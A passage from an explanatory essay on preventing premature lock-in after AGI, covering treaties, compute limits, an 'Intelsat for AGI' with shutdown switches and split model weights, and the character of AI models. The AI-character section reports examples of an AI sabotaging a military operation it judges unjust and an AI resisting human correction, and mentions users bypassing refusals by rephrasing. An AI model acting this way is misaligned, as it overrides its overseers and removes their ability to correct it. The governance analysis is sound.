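The middle reader gives each step at least a 40% chance, but gives all five together only about 5%. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists work on "grand challenges", where decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. By the favourable reader's estimates, an effort would reach that threshold only if it made the future about 0.4% better in the case where all five steps hold. The required improvement is 2% for the middle reader and 250% for the sceptic.

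A chain like this can make almost any claim look unlikely if it has enough links. It can also hide that a step might come true in several ways. If conquest, a treaty and the settlement of space each had an independent 20% chance of producing a lasting order, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of them would.

The last step needs the most care because backing the worse order does harm, so the chance of being wrong has to be subtracted from the chance of being right. If mistakes do as much harm as successes do good, someone who is right 75% of the time has a net figure of 50%, and someone who is right 60% of the time has a net figure of only 20%. At 50%, the expected gain is zero, however likely the other four steps are.

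## What governments and developers could do about lock-in

Helping to lock in a particular order does harm if that order turns out to be worse than the alternatives, so some proposals are meant only to delay the decision. Others are meant to improve what becomes permanent, change who decides, or make mistakes easier to undo. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) collects many of these ideas, though he expects many of them to turn out misguided or even harmful.

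### Slowing AI development

Slower AI progress would postpone many decisions at once. But if the United States held back, China could race ahead. MacAskill compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by breaking an agreement that both would prefer to see kept. He still sees some hope, because the leaders of both countries are already powerful and would have a lot to lose in an economy that doubled every six months. Each side would also probably learn from its spies if the other sped up, and could then speed up too. That would deter cheating unless the fastest stage of progress was over within weeks.

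A country with a long enough lead could slow its AI development without other countries' agreement. If it were nine months ahead, it could pause for three months and still be six months ahead, provided that nobody stole its models. Forethought suggests that the United States could build such a lead through investment, tighter security, export controls on chips and the recruitment of Chinese researchers. But other countries might see this as a bid for dominance and speed up their own work, and the leading country might decide not to slow down after all.

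A treaty could limit both sides directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one based on computing power. According to a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2026), each country would ban training runs above a certain size. Somewhat smaller runs would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and an international technical body could pause a run if its findings were alarming. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they say the political will does not exist. They also say new development methods could make the agreement less effective, presumably by letting developers do more with less computing power.

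Governments could also limit things that are easy to see, such as the number of power stations or chips that each country adds in a year. One country could cut first and wait for others to match it. These limits would slow industrial growth much more than they would slow improvements in software, which need no new buildings. Any rule that only the more responsible countries obey also gives the rest an advantage.

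### Laws that lapse unless renewed

Even with more time, governments would have to write some rules before understanding their effects. MacAskill proposes that every major new law or institution lapse after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators renew it. If AI sped up events, the period could instead end after a certain amount of computation. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every constitution and every law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

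MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, because joining did not commit them to permanent American leadership.

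But renewal can become a formality. The US Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. Expiry dates also apply to good laws, so a ruler who controlled the legislature could get rid of a bill of rights by letting it lapse.

Some decisions can't be temporary in practice. MacAskill thinks we don't yet know what rights to give AI systems, and suggests that the first laws on the subject should expire. That could work for a rule on how companies treat their models, but not for the right to vote. He expects digital beings to eventually outnumber humans by a huge margin, so if they could vote, they would soon hold almost all the votes on whether to renew that right. Giving them no rights could be just as hard to reverse, because people would get used to owning them and profiting from their work.

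### Claims to space resources

A ban on large claims in space would delay a division of resources that might be permanent. Forethought suggests that the ban could be a treaty, a rule that the leading countries set for their own companies, or a widely accepted norm. It could also take effect only after some trigger, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's.

Rapid space settlement seems so remote that few governments take the subject seriously. MacAskill thinks this could make small changes easy to obtain. An ordinary space law could include a clause making any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement, and probably nobody would object. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how much careless wording could matter. It refers throughout to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", although the other bodies in the solar system contain vastly more resources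 than the Moon.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an essay on the series that includes these proposals, objects that a space treaty passed now could be a mistake if superintelligent AI would later help people write a better one. This is a strong argument against deciding now how to divide the stars. It is a weaker argument against a temporary ban, which leaves the later treaty open, although a badly drafted ban could still be hard to replace if some countries came to benefit from it.

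### Who controls AGI

Delay would achieve little if one government or company then made every decision alone. Strengthening countries that already own part of the supply chain could spread control. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan make chips or equipment that AI developers can't easily replace, and new factories take years to build. These countries could bargain for a say in how the United States uses AGI, and other democracies could join them by building their own advanced chip factories and data centres.

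MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) goes much further and proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop large training runs outside the project and pay one or more companies to develop AGI inside it. Other countries, including China, could join later. Non-members that did not train frontier models would receive some of the profits, access to certain models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

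Each country's votes would depend on how much of the project it owned. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide those alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

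The second condition, the need for five other founders, could be the only restraint on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could meet the two-thirds requirement without any allies. MacAskill's draft treaty at the end of the note omits this condition. He describes the specifics as almost certainly wrong, and small slips like this are a good reason to work on the details before a crisis.

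MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over. Half the computing power would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting the whole would require six founders to agree. These measures would make it harder to seize power and easier to stop an attempt, but they might fail if the host government had already used the AI to find a way round them.

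The project could backfire even if everyone followed the rules. Committees might make it slow or careless, and more participants would mean more chances for spies. MacAskill wants its training runs to be perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project is far enough ahead to pause. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. The project would also put nearly all advanced AI under one organisation, which might turn into a world government. He tentatively prefers it to a purely American project, regulated private companies or a project run by the United Nations. The draft treaty is temporary, and members would have to negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

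### A month to write the treaties

*Idea* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a convention that would start only when AI crossed an agreed threshold. Technical benchmarks would define the threshold, and a panel of experts would confirm that AI had reached it. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems an intelligence explosion would bring. The threshold would have to come before the most dangerous systems, but late enough for delegates to get advice from advanced AI.

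Forethought thinks the convention might be feasible if countries could agree quickly enough, but doubts whether the enforcement and technical details would work. A month is very little time. The San Francisco conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, even though its delegates started from a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. Delegates to an AI convention would probably need drafts ready too, and whoever wrote them would strongly influence the result.

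The Charter also shows how long a hurried choice can last. Van der Merwe and Hadshar studied its history for lessons about AI in *Research note on the UN Charter*. In the EA Forum version, they judge that the veto for permanent members of the Security Council was probably close to inevitable, and contrast it with France's place among those members. President Roosevelt had at first imagined four "policemen" keeping the peace after the war, and France was not one of them, but it has now held its veto for more than eighty years.

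Any permanent member of the Security Council can block a change to the UN Charter. The drafters provided for a conference to review the Charter and put the question of holding it on the General Assembly's agenda for its tenth year, but it has never taken place. If a convention on AI relied on a similar promise, the review might never happen either. Intelsat's members did renegotiate, perhaps because they had agreed from the start that the first terms were interim. Van der Merwe and Hadshar spent 20 hours on their note, and experts did not review it, so it is only tentative evidence for these lessons.

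### The long reflection and viatopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make existential catastrophe very unlikely and keep it so, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then make irreversible choices. He calls the middle stage the long reflection.

MacAskill helped to promote the idea of a long reflection and later proposed a broader one, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes this as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody can yet say what that future would be. A long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see more, even though they don't yet know where they want to go.

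The proposal is a response to two older approaches. Utopians design a perfect society and try to build it, but later generations have found most of these designs appalling. The opposite approach, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering", is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together. For instance, we can't use it to decide whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down so that we can become wiser first.

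He suggests a viatopia would have things that are useful whatever a society wants, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. Most of these would be just as useful to a tyrant. The harder requirements are that many futures stay possible, that people are willing to reflect on their values, and that better arguments tend to win. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether better arguments tend to win in a society, since each side in a dispute thinks its own arguments are better.

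Keeping the future open also seems to require someone with the power to stop others from closing it. If one group could permanently settle other star systems, everyone else's reflection would come too late, so somebody would have to be able to prevent unauthorised launches anywhere, which is one of the main powers of a dominant institution. MacAskill says a viatopia might include enough stability that it can't easily be overturned, but whoever maintains that stability could use it to protect themselves. Hanson's warning about a central authority applies here.

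Removing the guardian that enforces the ban on launches would not solve the problem, because the most impatient group would then decide for everyone. People can choose how much power the guardian has. They could let it block launches but not make other laws, divide its controls between countries, or build its AI systems to stop enforcing the ban after fifty years. Each limit makes entrenchment harder, but also makes the guardian easier to defeat.

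### The character of AI models

AI developers already decide how their models behave when instructions are unclear or seem wrong, and these decisions could shape what becomes permanent. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, compare this to choosing humanity's whole future workforce. In 1991, Soviet coup leaders ordered an elite unit to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his allies were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed. If AI systems take over such military roles, their training will determine whether they refuse similar orders.

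Small details in how developers train an AI to obey the law could matter. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a general who tells an AI to build a new regiment that is loyal only to him and able to break the law. The AI always obeys the law itself, but nobody trained it to refuse to create systems that can break it, so it does as he asks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published documents that set out how their models should behave, and both companies can revise them at any time. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request. It also asks Claude, for now, to put human oversight above its own ethical judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a chain of command, with the company's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that use its models, then those from individual users.

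Competition might leave developers little choice over how their models behave, since customers could abandon a model that lectured them or refused too often. Users can also get around refusals by rephrasing a request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts or retraining an open model. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this narrows the options considerably, but they answer that only a few companies lead the field, and that constitutional crises are too rare for customers to choose a model by how it would behave in one. A developer could therefore make its model refuse to join a coup at almost no commercial cost. This is their best argument, though the rarity of such crises also makes it hard to test whether the training has worked.

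Early choices could also influence later ones. If people get used to AI that refuses unethical requests, they may be horrified by a model that doesn't, and regulators may write that expectation into law. If people get used to AI as a pure tool, the opposite could happen. Developers use each generation of models to help build the next, and Liu and colleagues found that models can pick up opinions from the models they learn from.

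Developers can also choose how much moral judgement to give a model. Forethought distinguishes AI that has good values from AI that accepts human correction and AI that is unable to do harm. Good values would matter most if humans lost control, because those values would affect what the AI did next. MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about morality and able to improve its views. He argues that an AI with a slightly wrong way of reasoning might correct its mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But an AI confident in its own moral reasoning might resist human correction. MacAskill doubts that companies will build the kind of AI he favours, because they prefer predictable, uncontroversial models.

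A model with strong principles could also provoke a backlash. In another of MacAskill and Davidson's examples, an AI sabotages a military operation that it reasonably believes to be unjust, and the government replaces it with a rival model that follows any order. To avoid this, they suggest "compromise alignment", in which developers agree on a model's rules in advance with a broad group of those who hold power. That could prevent a crisis or even a war, but it could also help keep those people in power. As MacAskill and Davidson point out, China's leaders will not want AI in other countries' armies to help overthrow the Communist Party, and a worldwide rule against doing so would protect the party for as long as the rule lasted.

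### Whether to wait or agree early

Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, which counts against the assumption in most of these proposals that it is better to wait because people will know more later. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of controlling everything, and each values a share s of the world's resources at √s. An equal split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each of them. Gambling on winning everything is worth half of √1, or 0.5, so both should want to agree to the split. Once one country has won, its share is worth 1 to it, and it would refuse a split that reduced that to 0.71.

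Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this argument about the United States and China. In its example, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and each country values resources logarithmically. Each would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give it 5,000.

The potential gain from a deal shrinks as one side pulls ahead. In the square-root example, a country with a chance p of winning will accept any share above p², and its rival any share above (1 − p)². That leaves 2p(1 − p) of the total to bargain over.

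| Stronger side's chance of winning | Surplus, square-root example | Surplus, Forethought's example |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 18% | 60% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% |

If the odds are even today and next year's news will push them to 90% for one side or the other, waiting a year will cut a deal's surplus from 50% to 18%. In Forethought's model, the expected surplus can never grow with time, even if one side is already well ahead. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but its rival can offer it a larger share for signing now.

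All this depends on what the leaders want. If a ruler values resources in direct proportion to his share, the split and the gamble are both worth 0.5 to him. If he values a share s at s², because he cares mostly about having everything, the split is worth only 0.25 while the gamble is still worth 0.5, so he will prefer to gamble. People who seize power by force may be more like this second ruler than like the cautious governments in the model.

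The winner's refusal to share at the end is a bigger problem. If neither side would keep its word, the agreement changes nothing and each is back to 0.5. If only one would, that side shares when it wins and gets nothing when it loses, so the deal is worth 0.35 to it and 0.85 to the other side. A treaty that relies on trust is worse than no treaty for a side that keeps its word when the other doesn't. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* commented that powerful countries have often broken deals once they no longer needed them.

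Forethought's paper proposes that the two countries grow in step, so that each can retaliate against small breaches before the other gets too far ahead. Arms control worked similarly, with satellites and inspections to check compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even limited defences so that both sides stayed vulnerable. The method fails if a country can secretly build something that lets it win immediately, which may be easier with AI than with missiles. The countries could also create a joint force run by AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, or merge important functions, as European countries did with trade and currency, until neither could easily fight the other. The author is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these approaches would work, but is fairly unsure.

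An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad deal. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which may have made it easier to sign when nobody knew what the continent was worth. But the country that was stronger at renewal would get better terms, so both countries would have a reason to race as the date approached, and much of the benefit of agreeing early would disappear.

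A deal between two powers also leaves out nearly four-fifths of the world's people. They might be no worse off than if one country took everything, but the deal could prevent a wider agreement that would have left them much better off.

Individuals could make early deals too. Suppose there is an equal chance that Annie and Bob will both have 100 units of wealth or both have 10, and Bob is much more afraid of ending up poor. He could promise Annie 30 units if they become rich, in return for 8 from her if they become poor. Bob would be safer, and Annie's expected wealth would rise from 55 to 66. But courts might not enforce such a contract, because in most common-law countries people generally can't sign away income from an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.

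People who make early deals might also sign away things they don't understand. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Many quickly sold them for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought suggests letting people commit only a limited part of their future resources, perhaps 10%, and letting a later review cancel deals that were clearly unwise when made. Early deals could also settle who owns what but leave open how the owners will use it. That would keep some of the benefits of both agreeing early and waiting.

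### How durable present arrangements are

A treaty to divide the future would have to last far longer than recent promises about AI have. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company did pause some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, so it can still choose to stop. But a pledge that a company can set aside because of competition offers little protection in a race, when it would matter most.

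Binding law has been somewhat harder to change than company policy. Anthropic could rewrite its policy alone, but the European Union needed new legislation to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. Many of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. Legislators moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, before most of the duties had applied. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also describes new bans, due to start in December 2026, on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

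In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies agreed on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so any of the companies could ignore it, and a later president could drop it.

Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two governments, with the next exchange due by November. The two sides used different names for the dialogue. Axios called it a "super intelligence" dialogue in its report on the announcement, while the Chinese government called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither country has agreed to limit anything. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit anything either, but the two governments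 signed their first agreements to restrict nuclear arms nine years later.
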